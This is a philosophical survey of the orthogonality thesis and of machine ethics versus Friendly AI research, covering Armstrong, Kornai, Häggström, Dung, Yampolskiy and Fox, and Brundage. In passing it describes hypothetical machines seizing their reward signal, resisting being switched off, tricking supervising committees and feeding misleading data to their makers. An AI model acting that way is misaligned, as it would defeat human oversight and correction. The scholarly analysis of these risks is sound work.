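Armstrong's argument begins with agents that could exist in theory. No other agent can collect more reward than AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, by more than a fixed margin. AIXI works for any reward, so anyone who can measure progress towards a goal can make it pursue that goal. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an agent with AIXI's impossible resources trying to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. If it succeeded, a highly intelligent real-world agent with that goal would be possible.

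Someone who denies this has to say that, for some goal, a human society couldn't design a machine with that goal even with a million years, huge resources and a very strong motive. As a motive, Armstrong suggests that a powerful and truthful being might threaten to destroy everyone unless they produced the design, and promise that nobody would ever use it. He finds it incredible that they would be bound to fail.

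This step has a gap, because AIXI pursues reward rather than the thing the reward is meant to measure. An AIXI rewarded for paperclips might get more reward by seizing control of the reward signal than by making paperclips. But this does little to support the view that intelligence brings morality, since an agent that pursues only reward isn't moral either.

Armstrong next argues that if people can build machines of human-level intelligence, they can give those machines an extremely wide range of goals. Some designs have a separate utility function, which a programmer can replace. For other designs, he points to the range of goals among humans, who include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. A digital copy of any of these people would have the same goals as the original. Engineers could then push the goals further, for example by rewarding a copied saint for increasingly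 saintly behaviour.

To cover stranger goals, Armstrong points out that people will do almost anything with a gun to their head. Someone told at gunpoint to push buttons in a certain order will do it very carefully, although their final goal is only to avoid being shot, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. Armstrong then imagines combining the victim and the gunman in one machine. One part would be as clever as a human and would want above all to survive. The other, which needn't be clever, would measure progress towards some goal and erase the first part if there was none. The machine as a whole would pursue whatever goal the second part measured.

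The last stage extends the result to any superintelligence that people could build, directly or through other machines. Armstrong thought the thesis was most vulnerable here, because the building process might not be able to produce superintelligences with every goal. He distinguished two ways of denying the thesis. "Incompleteness" is the view that large categories of goals cannot be produced, and "convergence" is the view that every superintelligence would end up with one of a few goals. People who expect machines to become moral usually believe in convergence, which is a much stronger claim. It implies that designers who knew about convergence and tried everything to prevent it would still fail, even if they were themselves machines with immoral goals.

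Armstrong's best argument at this stage is about an "Oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions accurately. If somebody connected an Oracle to a human-level machine whose goal was to make paperclips, the machine could ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that produced the most paperclips. Together they would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Armstrong says that anyone who denies the thesis must therefore deny that an Oracle could be built, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

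A Kantian could object that the pair is not a single rational agent. But Armstrong counts anything as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so the pair qualifies, and it would be just as dangerous whatever we called it. A better objection is that the Oracle might have a conscience. If great intelligence brought morality, the Oracle could answer questions about paperclips but might refuse once it saw what the answers were for. Nobody could then build an Oracle that answered everyone, as Armstrong says, but that result is less absurd than he makes it sound.

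Armstrong also suggests having a committee of human-level machines supervise a superintelligence and check that it serves their goal. He concedes that this fails if the superintelligence is clever enough to trick any committee. He claims to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, but not to have proved it. He concludes that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so designers will have to put the goals in carefully.

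Armstrong's article appeared in the twelfth volume of *Analysis and Metaphysics*, a philosophy journal from Addleton Academic Publishers. The journal isn't one of the discipline's leading ones, so publication there is little evidence of what moral philosophers thought of the argument. It is a different journal from the much better-known *Analysis*, which published a defence of the same thesis eleven years later.

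### Kornai's theorem

Armstrong called the argument that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally "a surprisingly common one", and gave as an example the version Kornai had presented at Oxford in 2012. Kornai, of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences and Boston University, published it in 2014 as *Bounding the impact of AGI*, after the reviews for the journal issue. The paper starts from the fact that mathematics limits every machine, however clever. For example, we know that no machine will ever square the circle with ruler and compass, without knowing anything about its goals or software. Kornai wanted a moral theorem that would bind machines in the same way.

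He looked to mathematics because he thought physical safeguards could never be reliable enough. He estimated that safety would require no more than one error in 10^64 logical operations, while the best measurements in physics are accurate to about 12 digits. Mathematicians also make mistakes, and he estimated an error rate of at least one per million papers, based on three documented errors in at most three million papers. He therefore wanted a short proof that a computer could check.

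For the proof he turned to Alan Gewirth's book *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth begins with an agent that can act for a purpose and reason about what it does, and that has no moral beliefs. He tries to show that such an agent contradicts itself unless it respects the freedom and well-being of other agents. Kornai lists seven main steps. A paperclip maximiser might respond to them as follows:

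1. *I do something voluntarily for a purpose.* The machine orders steel wire in order to make paperclips, so it can hardly disagree. It could refuse by denying that there is any "I", as Kornai thinks a loose coalition of programs might.
2. *My purpose is good.* "Good" means only that the agent values it, and paperclips are all the machine values.
3. *I need freedom and well-being in order to act.* The machine can't make paperclips if somebody locks it up or takes it apart. Kornai points out that this resembles Omohundro's drives. The machine could add that its own actions are dispensable, since another machine might make paperclips just as well.
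4. *My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods.* The machine can accept this if it means that they are useful for making paperclips. It would give them up if melting itself down would produce more.
5. *I have a right to my freedom and well-being.* The machine can refuse here. It wants people not to switch it off and will stop them if it can, but it doesn't have to think that they owe it anything.
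6. *Other agents have this right too.* If the machine has claimed a right, it could still say that it has the right as a maker of paperclips, and that humans make too few.
7. *Every agent has this right.* The machine could agree but deny that humans are agents, or it could agree and carry on as before.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Gewirth's defence is roughly that an agent that doesn't claim the right has to accept that others are permitted to interfere with it, which it can't do while regarding its freedom as necessary. But the machine need not have any view about what others are permitted to do. It can predict what they will do and act accordingly. A chess player can hope that her opponent will overlook a threat, and she doesn't have to think he has a duty to overlook it.

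Gewirth is more persuasive about the sixth step. If the machine claimed its right because it has purposes and needs freedom to pursue them, the same reason applies to humans, however many paperclips they make. So a machine that accepted the fifth step on Gewirth's grounds would have trouble rejecting the sixth.

Kornai says only that Gewirth's argument will bind machines if somebody can prove it formally. In that case, he thinks, it would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for every machine clever enough to understand it. He quotes critics of the argument, including the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who wrote that Gewirth's central thesis "just has to be wrong". A formal proof would be a large undertaking. Gewirth's book runs to 380 pages, and another philosopher's outline takes 60. By comparison, a team of 15 people needed six years to verify a 255-page mathematical proof by computer.

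Kornai's comparison with squaring the circle fails here, because a machine cannot square the circle whether or not it believes the theorem, but it can violate somebody's rights even after accepting Gewirth's theorem. A proof could show at most that the machine would be contradicting itself. Kornai concedes that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that people live with it all the time. He also mentions Robert Nozick's observation that a philosopher can offer only rational reasons for being rational.

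The machine could also deny that humans are agents. Kornai notes that people have often denied their opponents' rights by declaring them subhuman, and that few of us worry about the freedom of termites. A machine far cleverer than we are might see us much the same way. Kornai's theorem would also need a guarantee that machines will recognise us as agents, which Gewirth's argument doesn't supply.

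Kornai had a more modest aim than most people who want moral machines. He did not expect the principle to make machines helpful or to preserve everything humans value, and he did not want to rely on machines' moral judgement in general. He could imagine them deciding, on moral grounds, to wipe out everyone except one family and start again.

### Feeling someone else's pain

Unlike Kornai, who hoped to get morality from logic, the British philosopher David Pearce hoped to get it from knowledge in his chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*. He grants that benevolence and intelligence seem independent at first, since some sociopaths do well on IQ tests, know that their victims are suffering and don't care. But Pearce thinks that their knowledge is incomplete because they can't represent what the pain is like.

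Pearce illustrates the difference with mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which a person who sees you cut yourself may feel pain too. He imagines a "Full-Spectrum Superintelligence" that has this ability in a far more general form and understands your feelings better than you do. It could not wantonly hurt you, because it would feel your pain as its own. The argument is realist in that it treats your pain as an objective feature of the world. In his view, someone who is indifferent to it has therefore made an intellectual mistake, much like getting a measurement wrong.

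Feeling another person's pain does not lead to helping them as reliably as Pearce suggests. Someone who feels a stab of pain at the sight of an injury may look away instead of helping. A machine that disliked other people's pain could end it by killing them quickly in their sleep. Pearce also assumes that the machine would find the pain as unwelcome as we do. If so, its designers have given it a motive as well as an understanding of pain, and a defender of the orthogonality thesis can say that the motive, rather than the understanding, would lead it to help.

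Pearce's benevolent superintelligence might not be good for humans. He says it might turn a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel", and he doubts it would want humans to continue in their present form. A machine could care about all suffering and still see no reason to keep humans, whereas Chalmers had presumed that supermoral machines would be benign.

The main reply is that a machine may not need this kind of understanding to be powerful. Pearce largely concedes this. He says that an unconscious machine might turn all the world's matter into something that feels pleasure or something that feels pain, without any insight into what it was doing. He does not count such a machine as a full superintelligence, but it would still be dangerous.

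Pearce argues that an unconscious machine would have trouble outwitting people because it couldn't understand their minds from the inside, and working out their behaviour from physics would take longer than the age of the universe. But he admits this isn't decisive. Statistics and crude regularities already predict a good deal of what people do, and a machine can deceive someone if it knows how they will react, even if it doesn't know what it is like to be them.

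He also claims that ordinary computers will never be conscious in any important way. This claim is part of a theory about quantum processes in the brain, which he says is not a mainstream view. He cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that heat would destroy the necessary quantum states within 10^−13 seconds.

### Two kinds of intelligence

In 2012, Colin Allen asked why a machine able to discover the orbits of the planets shouldn't also be able to discover how to be nice. Vincent Müller, who organised the Thessaloniki and Oxford conferences, and his colleague Michael Cannon developed this objection more fully in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reduce the standard argument to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They conclude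 that the argument is invalid because "intelligence" means different things in the two premises.

According to Müller and Cannon, when people predict superintelligence, they mean general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. When they defend the orthogonality thesis, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises if "intelligence" is understood differently in each. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who looks for the best way to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

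Müller and Cannon apply this to an imaginary, far more powerful version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the program can work out that it would help to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or even to kill all humans. But it supposedly can't conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can reason about the world outside the game should be unable to question its goal.

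Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. Its defenders could say that no goal is really better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover, or that a machine might see what is right but have no motive to do it. Müller and Cannon reply that both assumptions need a defence, and that the people who warn of existential risk had not given one for the first. This is unfair to Bostrom, who had argued in 2012 that a stronger desire might outweigh a moral belief. Müller and Cannon quote only his remark that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume.

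The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since it would outdo us in ethics, among other subjects. But he argues that, like Omohundro's book-loving agent, it would judge any change of goal by the goal it already had. A paperclip maximiser that considered preserving ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, and so would nearly always keep its original one.

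Häggström also answers the complaint about AlphaGo, arguing that a superintelligence can consider any proposition that we can but won't accept false ones. Raising its intelligence makes it less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, and the program is right not to believe otherwise.

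Häggström recognises that this answer works only if "better" has no meaning apart from somebody's goals, which a moral realist would deny. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow outlook, and he had replied that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. He later saw that this reply was circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what is in dispute.

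Häggström allows one kind of exception, for threats and bargains. Suppose a stronger machine captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. It offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the captive refuses. The captive will change its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

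Because of cases like this, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) separates two versions of the thesis. Under the strong version, nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in any environment. Under the weak version, they need only be combinable in some environment. Bargains of this kind count against the strong version, but they don't make the machine more moral.

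Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), a short article in *Analysis*, adds that Müller and Cannon misread the thesis. The thesis is that intelligence is independent of final goals, not of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to act on them. Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning about the world and learning to respond to moral considerations might depend on each other. In that case, engineers might not be able to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Dung answers Railton with the same distinction between moral reasoning and final goals.

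This answer to Railton's suggestion is inadequate because the suggestion is about what people are likely to build. Dung notes that Railton doesn't claim a superintelligence must be moral, so the two could both be right. If Railton meant that the machine would be disposed to respond well, and not just to know what a good response would be, then the difference between understanding and motive doesn't fully answer him.

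Humans seem to revise even their deepest goals, so Dung has to explain why machines wouldn't. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. Alternatively, he suggests, humans may differ from machines whose goals come from a training process unrelated to their reasoning. Häggström argues that people change their goals because they have no clear idea what they want, and that the closest human equivalent to a paperclip maximiser is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin.

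### What a moral realist would have to show

Häggström set out a more promising route to moral machines in a 2019 article in the journal *Foresight*, and later named it the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in his reply to Müller and Cannon. It requires that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and that any such agent that knows it will act on it. If all three conditions held, the paperclip maximiser could be expected to give up paperclips. Häggström doubts that they all hold, but concedes that if they did, most of his own reasoning about goals would fail.

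Each part of the Tall Order has respectable supporters. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

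Even people who hold both views may not be committed to the conclusion that a superintelligence would act morally. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. The Tall Order also requires moral knowledge to override competing motives every time, which few internalists would claim.

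Dung then grants the strongest form of internalism and argues that it still doesn't help. He says internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how judgements affect behaviour. If a professor of ethics gave excellent advice but had no motivation to follow it, internalists would say that the professor wasn't really making moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung says "is not comforting."

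A realist can still object that a machine which can't make genuine moral judgements lacks some knowledge, and Bostrom's extra moral faculty was one way to explain that gap. Dung explains it by saying that the machine lacks a motive, which no amount of intelligence supplies. To defend the Tall Order, a realist would have to show that intelligence alone is enough for genuine moral judgement, and internalism doesn't show that.

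*Against Coercion* (2026) returns to the realist hope, comparing moral truths to mathematical ones, as Kornai had. It argues that if moral truths are real in that sense, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about them. A machine that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt the true values whether or not its designers wanted it to. But the work also stresses that moral laws, unlike physical ones, can be broken, and that nobody would deserve praise or blame otherwise. If so, a machine could be a genuine moral agent, know the moral law and still break it.

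Even a machine that acted morally might not spare us. Häggström considers a possibility raised in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on it would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are very far from that. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which the machine would leave us the Milky Way and use almost all the rest of the accessible universe for this purpose, but a perfectly moral machine might not agree to it.

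Häggström concludes that uncertainty about the Tall Order lowers the risk from AI but does not remove it. If someone puts the risk at 10 per cent if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true, and gives the Tall Order a 30 per cent chance of being true, the overall risk is 7 per cent. This seems the right way to treat a metaethical theory that may be false, and it shows how confident in moral realism one would have to be for the other precautions to be unnecessary.

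### Do abilities need particular goals?

Dung thinks that critics of the thesis have chosen the wrong line of attack, and should instead show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has certain goals. He finds some evidence against such a link in reinforcement learning, where engineers can choose almost any reward and a capable system will become good at getting it. Some programs that play video games, for example, score more by moving in circles forever than by playing properly, so they become very skilful at something pointless, much like the paperclip maximiser.

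Dung acknowledges that a video game is a narrow task, and that perhaps only some rewards can produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs. He also cites a claim that systems trained purely by imitating examples have no goals, in which case the evidence wouldn't apply to them. Armstrong had argued that people could give any goal to a machine once they had built it. Dung leaves open whether some goals would prevent them from building it.

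*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the kind of objection Dung asked for. It argues that intelligence cannot be separated from values, because perception, learning and reasoning all evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic. A philosopher in Dreyfus's tradition might have made a similar objection to Bostrom in 2012.

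Animal intelligence may well come with caring about survival and flourishing, but intelligent machines don't have to be produced by evolution. The values that evolution gives an organism are also mostly about its own survival and that of its relatives. A tiger has such values and still kills goats. If every intelligent machine had to care about surviving and flourishing, it would be less likely to turn the Earth into paperclips, but it would have its own reason to compete with us.

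Other critics appeal to how current systems behave. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) used a language model to classify the causes of 13,058 bad decisions by robots in 783 works of science fiction. The most common cause was misinterpreting instructions, at 14.8 per cent, while a lack of empathy accounted for only 0.5 per cent. When the researchers gave a model the paperclip scenario, its answers showed an understanding of ethics and of what people had intended. They concluded that their data appeared to challenge the orthogonality thesis.

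The thesis allows for machines with good goals as well as bad ones, so a well-behaved model can't refute it. The result is more relevant to what people will build, because companies train their models to give answers like these. But as Dung would point out, the result is evidence that the model understands what is right, which a paperclip maximiser could also understand.

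## Machine ethicists on superintelligence and Friendly AI

Machine ethicists had more reason than most philosophers to be interested in Friendly AI, since they too were trying to make machines behave well. But they mostly had in mind machines much weaker than a superintelligence. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave et al., 2019) reserves the term "machine ethics" for attempts to build ethical machines and for theory that helps people build them. It also uses a classification of ethical agents by James Moor, who later co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses*. An "implicit" ethical agent, such as an autopilot, is designed to be safe but is given no moral principles. An "explicit" agent uses moral principles to choose what to do, and a "full" agent makes moral judgements and can justify them, as human adults do.

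### Limited machines first

Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025) trace machine ethics to two pairs of authors: Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. Wallach, an ethicist at Yale's bioethics centre, and Allen published *Moral Machines* in 2009. In an article adapted from a talk about *Moral Machines*, Wallach (2010) calls the book the first to map the field and lists "friendly AI" among the field's names.

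Wallach and Allen argue that machines need some ability to make moral decisions because their designers can no longer predict how they will respond to new inputs. They don't claim that such a machine would be responsible for its actions. A chess program can win a tournament without getting any credit, and an "artificial moral agent" might likewise behave well even if it made no sense to praise or punish it.

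Most of the book is about how to implement ethics in a computer. In a "top-down" approach, programmers give the machine a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In a "bottom-up" approach, the machine learns what is acceptable, as a child does, or programmers try to reproduce the evolution of a moral sense. Wallach and Allen also consider combining the two, and ask whether a machine would need emotions, a body or an understanding of other minds.

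They discuss superintelligence in the last chapter, where one of three sections covers the singularity and the difficulty of keeping very intelligent machines friendly. They complain there that articles on building moral abilities into machines are far fewer than the "flood" of writing on speculative futures. Their complaint is compatible with Chalmers's about academic neglect, because much of the flood came from outside the universities.

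Wallach started with limited systems mainly because predictions of human-level AI didn't explain "how do we get from here to there". He also thought officials would struggle to separate urgent problems from speculative ones. The book gives an example from Peter Norvig of Google of a problem that could arise without superintelligence. If computers drove half the cars in the United States, and road deaths fell from about 42,000 a year to 31,000, the manufacturers might still face ten thousand lawsuits over the deaths their cars caused.

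The blog Bayesian Investor, in a review also titled *Moral Machines* (2009), called Wallach and Allen's book "complacent" about superhuman AI. According to the reviewer, Wallach and Allen mention an argument that any AI would value humans because our varied ideas would help it search for new ones. The reviewer asked what would stop such an AI from tampering with human minds to make them more varied. This is a good objection, and Muehlhauser and Helm later used the same kind of reasoning in their story of the Golem Genie. The reviewer also reports that Wallach and Allen wondered if advocates of Friendly AI were trying to calm people's fears. In the reviewer's experience, those advocates were trying to make AI researchers more afraid.

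Allen defended limited systems again in 2011, in an exchange with the moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy below an online extract of his essay on moral machines. Dancy, a particularist, thinks that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may not do so in another. He pointed out that people who understand negligence can recognise it case by case, although there are no general criteria for it. He argued that we have no idea how to build a machine that follows moral principles and shouldn't be trying to, and that we should want one that responds as a wise person would. He suggested that a neural network might learn this from examples, and that engineers might then copy the skill directly into other machines, which nobody can do with people.

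Allen agreed with much of this and said he regarded moral principles as rules of thumb. But he wanted "a much more detailed case about the potential risks" before giving up on building something more limited. He added that subtle judgement is hard to produce in any area, not only ethics, and that this was one reason he thought AI enthusiasts were too optimistic about general intelligence.

If Allen was right, superintelligence was a long way off. But this is reassuring only if a machine needs the same subtle judgement to become powerful as it needs to behave well. If it needs less, people might build a dangerous machine long before they know how to build one that behaves well.

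The Andersons' collection, *Machine Ethics*, appeared in 2011. An old copy of Wikipedia's article *Machine ethics* traces the book to a symposium that the main American society for AI research held in 2005. Bill Hibbard, whose smile-recognising machines Yudkowsky later criticised, had already submitted a paper on superintelligence to that symposium. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) argued that human societies have been moving towards equality, and that intelligent machines could reverse this by ending the roughly equal distribution of intelligence. He called for a political movement to regulate the machines' motives. Writers on AI risk nevertheless later cited the 2011 collection as an example of work on immediate uses of existing AI.

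### Four assumptions about weak machines

Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton, visiting fellows at Yudkowsky's institute, presented two three-page papers at a conference on computing and philosophy in Tokyo in October 2009. The first, *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009), accepts that machine ethicists' usual assumptions fit the near future well, but argues that they may fail for machines at or above the human level.

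They begin with a distinction from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). A "situation-action machine" follows rules for responding to particular stimuli. A "choice machine" maximises expected utility, like Omohundro's rational agents. Suppose a care robot has the rule "if the patient falls, phone the nurse". The purpose of the rule is to get help for the patient, but the robot has no representation of that purpose, so if the phone is broken it will keep dialling. A choice machine with the goal of getting help could knock on a neighbour's door.

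Rules of the first kind work as long as the circumstances that make them sensible stay the same. Shulman and colleagues list four such circumstances, and say what designers would have to achieve without them:

- **The machine can't alter its own design.** If it can, its makers need to give it goals that it won't want to rewrite.
- **Humans are stronger than the machine**, and can therefore use rewards and threats to make it cooperate. If they aren't, it has to want the same outcomes as people for their own sake.
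- **Engineers can test the machine in conditions much like those in which people will use it.** But as a machine becomes more sophisticated, its knowledge, abilities and incentives change, so motives that were harmless in earlier tests may become catastrophic.
- **Engineers improve the machine in small steps, under supervision.** An intelligence explosion could take it past them suddenly and leave it free to act on whatever goals it had at the time.

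Only the last item depends on an intelligence explosion. A machine might gradually become too strong to punish, or move into work that nobody had tested it for. This makes the argument more robust than Bostrom's most frightening case, which relied on a machine that quickly outpaced its rivals. But Shulman and colleagues show only that the usual methods lose their justification when the assumptions fail. A machine trained under supervision might still behave well afterwards, though its makers would have less reason to expect it.

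They conclude that designers of very capable machines will need something close to a choice machine, with values that fully reflect humanity's. This remedy is risky too, because a choice machine's flexibility also helps it find unexpected ways to pursue a goal that is slightly wrong. They admit the task is hard, partly because people can't observe what causes their own moral intuitions. They ask machine ethicists to start the research early, since nobody knows when people will need the results.

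### Why not just program a moral theory?

The second Tokyo paper, *Which consequentialism? Machine ethics and moral divergence* (2009), is about the difficulty of giving a machine a standard moral theory, consequentialism, in place of a description of human values. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, which sounds much like maximising a utility function, so their theories look the easiest to program. But consequentialism is a family of theories with many "free variables", details that each version has to settle and on which people's intuitions conflict.

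*Moral divergence*, a LessWrong wiki article about the paper, gives several examples. Utilitarians who value pleasure disagree about how much each pleasant or painful state is worth. Those who value satisfying preferences disagree about what a preference is and whether satisfying one counts if the person never finds out. All of them have to compare different people's welfare and decide whether to add or average the results.

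Whether a powerful machine adds up people's welfare or averages it could matter enormously. Imagine one world with a billion people who each have a welfare of 10, and another with 20 billion people who each have a welfare of 1. A machine that maximised total welfare would choose the second world, where the total is twice as high (20 billion against 10 billion). One that maximised average welfare would choose the first, where the average is ten times as high. Two human philosophers who disagree about this can still both support building a hospital, because neither will ever choose the size of the population.

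Shulman and colleagues think it is a mistake to expect machines programmed with different versions of consequentialism to behave alike, even though those versions do seem to recommend roughly similar actions in ordinary life. They cite psychological research suggesting that moral decisions come largely from unconscious intuitions, and that the principles people give are mostly rationalisations. A man who says that only pleasure matters may never consider drugging his neighbours, because he has intuitions that his theory leaves out and that a machine programmed with the theory would lack.

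They also doubt that philosophers will agree on a theory through debate alone. They are cautious about the bottom-up alternative because a machine that learns from examples may generalise from them wrongly, as the tank-spotting network in Yudkowsky's example supposedly did. They recommend that machine ethicists draw on moral psychology, neuroscience and experimental philosophy. These fields could help people identify their intuitions, but some common intuitions are prejudices, and somebody would still have to decide which ones a machine should share.

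### Safety engineering instead of ethics

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was much blunter at Müller's Thessaloniki conference in 2011. His paper, subtitled "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach", appeared in the conference book, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Judging by their titles, three of the seven papers in the book's section on ethics and society were about controlling dangerous AI, two by Yampolskiy and one by Stuart Armstrong.

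Yampolskiy developed the case with Joshua Fox, an associate of the Singularity Institute, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), published in the philosophy journal *Topoi*. They complain that machine ethics has grown quickly without making real progress. They say most of its papers do little more than argue about which school of human ethics to put into machines, and nearly all are about machines no smarter than humans. They think that no set of rules can cover every situation, and that a machine smarter than its makers could get around the rules if it chose to.

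They also would not be reassured by a machine that passed a "moral Turing test" by answering moral questions as a human would. The test measures how well the machine predicts our answers, not whether it has any motive to act on them. Allen and two colleagues proposed the test in a 2000 paper, which Yampolskiy and Fox cite for the further point that human behaviour is too flawed to be a good standard.

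Yampolskiy and Fox also consider whether a machine could earn our trust. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that people benefit from being reliably honest if others can tell that they are, because others will then cooperate with them. A machine could make its honesty easier to verify than a person's by letting people inspect its source code. If weak early machines had an incentive to adopt good dispositions that people could verify, they might keep those dispositions after becoming strong enough to cheat. But Yampolskiy and Fox warn that a machine's ability to deceive might grow faster than its ability to give proof that humans can check, in which case an appearance of benevolence would do more harm than good.

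Yampolskiy and Fox instead want "AI safety engineering". For machines designed from scratch, engineers would define goals that help humanity and ensure, preferably with a mathematical proof, that the machine kept those goals as it improved itself. For machines modelled on the brain, they would try to keep the machine's human values from being corrupted. Yampolskiy and Fox regard confining a machine as only a stopgap.

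Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal would not really replace machine ethics. They want goals that take account of all human values, but they say that those values are inconsistent and that no single code could satisfy everybody. Engineers would therefore have to make the kind of choice that Yampolskiy and Fox criticise machine ethicists for debating. The more important disagreement is about what to do after that choice. Yampolskiy and Fox want the machine to be stable, so they don't want a full ethical agent that deliberates and reaches uncertain conclusions. Stability would protect people if the engineers chose well, but it would preserve a bad choice just as reliably.

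Allen and Wallach came closest to answering Yampolskiy in a chapter of *Robot Ethics* (MIT Press), though they were replying to critics who thought *Moral Machines* had neglected Friendly AI. A LessWrong post, *Allen Wallach on Friendly AI*, quotes the reply. In it, they describe two separate groups concerned with machine safety, which formed around different expectations of how sophisticated machines would soon become. They agree that the stable goal systems Yudkowsky wanted would be valuable for artificial moral agents, but ask whether anyone will manage to develop them and what other advances must come first. They add that sophisticated machine learning would also be useful, but that discussing its application is "speculative" until it exists.

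The reply explains why two sensible groups might work on different things, but it doesn't address Shulman and colleagues' point that people may need the research before it is clear that they need it. The post's author wrote, "Not much to this." One commenter sided with Allen and Wallach, arguing that general AI might not be a utility maximiser and that people should first build and study a less intelligent one. Another answered that the lessons might not apply to a more intelligent machine, and that a machine more intelligent than its makers realised could give them misleading data.

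### Brundage on what ethics can't guarantee

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, published *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) in the journal issue that came out of the 2012 Oxford conference. He accepts that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations, but argues that it can't guarantee such behaviour, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world.

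The limit that ethics sets resembles the one in the second Tokyo paper. If people's intuitions conflict, some people will object to whatever a machine does, however well it follows its instructions. If Dancy is right about negligence, there are also moral distinctions that nobody can state as general criteria.

Computation would limit even a machine with a perfect moral theory. Suppose it chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps and compares every possible plan. There are 10^20 plans, so at a billion plans a second it would need more than 3,000 years. A computer a million times faster could finish in just over a day, but planning six more steps would bring the time back to more than 3,000 years. Any real machine, including a superintelligence, will therefore have to take shortcuts that can miss harmful results.

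A machine may also misunderstand the world, however fast it thinks. It might lack information or meet a situation unlike any it has learned from, and it has to act among people and other machines whose behaviour it can't fully predict. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, rapid automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in the stock market.

Brundage also argues that machine ethics wouldn't ensure good results for society even if researchers solved all its technical problems. An honest and considerate machine could still put many people out of work, and people who knew how to build ethical machines could still choose to build other kinds.

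The lack of a guarantee matters more for some machines than for others. If each decision independently has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one such error in a million decisions is about 63 per cent. A company that makes driverless cars can investigate each accident and correct the software. People might not get the chance to correct a superintelligence, so an error rate that is tolerable in a car could be disastrous in a superintelligence.

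Brundage's conclusion therefore supports Yampolskiy and Fox's doubts about machine ethics, but it also raises a problem for their remedy. A proof that a machine will keep its goals doesn't show that those goals are right or that the machine will correctly foresee the effects of its actions.

### Who read whom

Yampolskiy's tone was milder in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey he wrote with Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015). The survey sorts the proposals into three groups: things society could do, external constraints on machines, and ways of designing machines to be safe. It is 33 pages long and cites more than 300 works. It appeared as an invited comment in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, so its publication is little evidence of what philosophers or machine ethicists thought. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out too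 late for the survey to take proper account of it.

Machine ethicists describe their field as a response to a real problem: people have fewer chances to step in as machines become more autonomous. They think general AI will need more robust solutions because it would be more autonomous still. They also repeat the familiar warning that human values are hard to specify.

For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favour regulation, confinement, machines that only answer questions, machines with deliberate weaknesses in their motivation, and merging humans with machines. For the long term, they think the most promising approaches are value learning, in which a machine learns what people value instead of being given a complete list, and designs that resemble the human mind. Both have much in common with the bottom-up methods in *Moral Machines*. Yampolskiy had called machine ethics a wrong approach,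 but he and Sotala were recommending something close to part of it.

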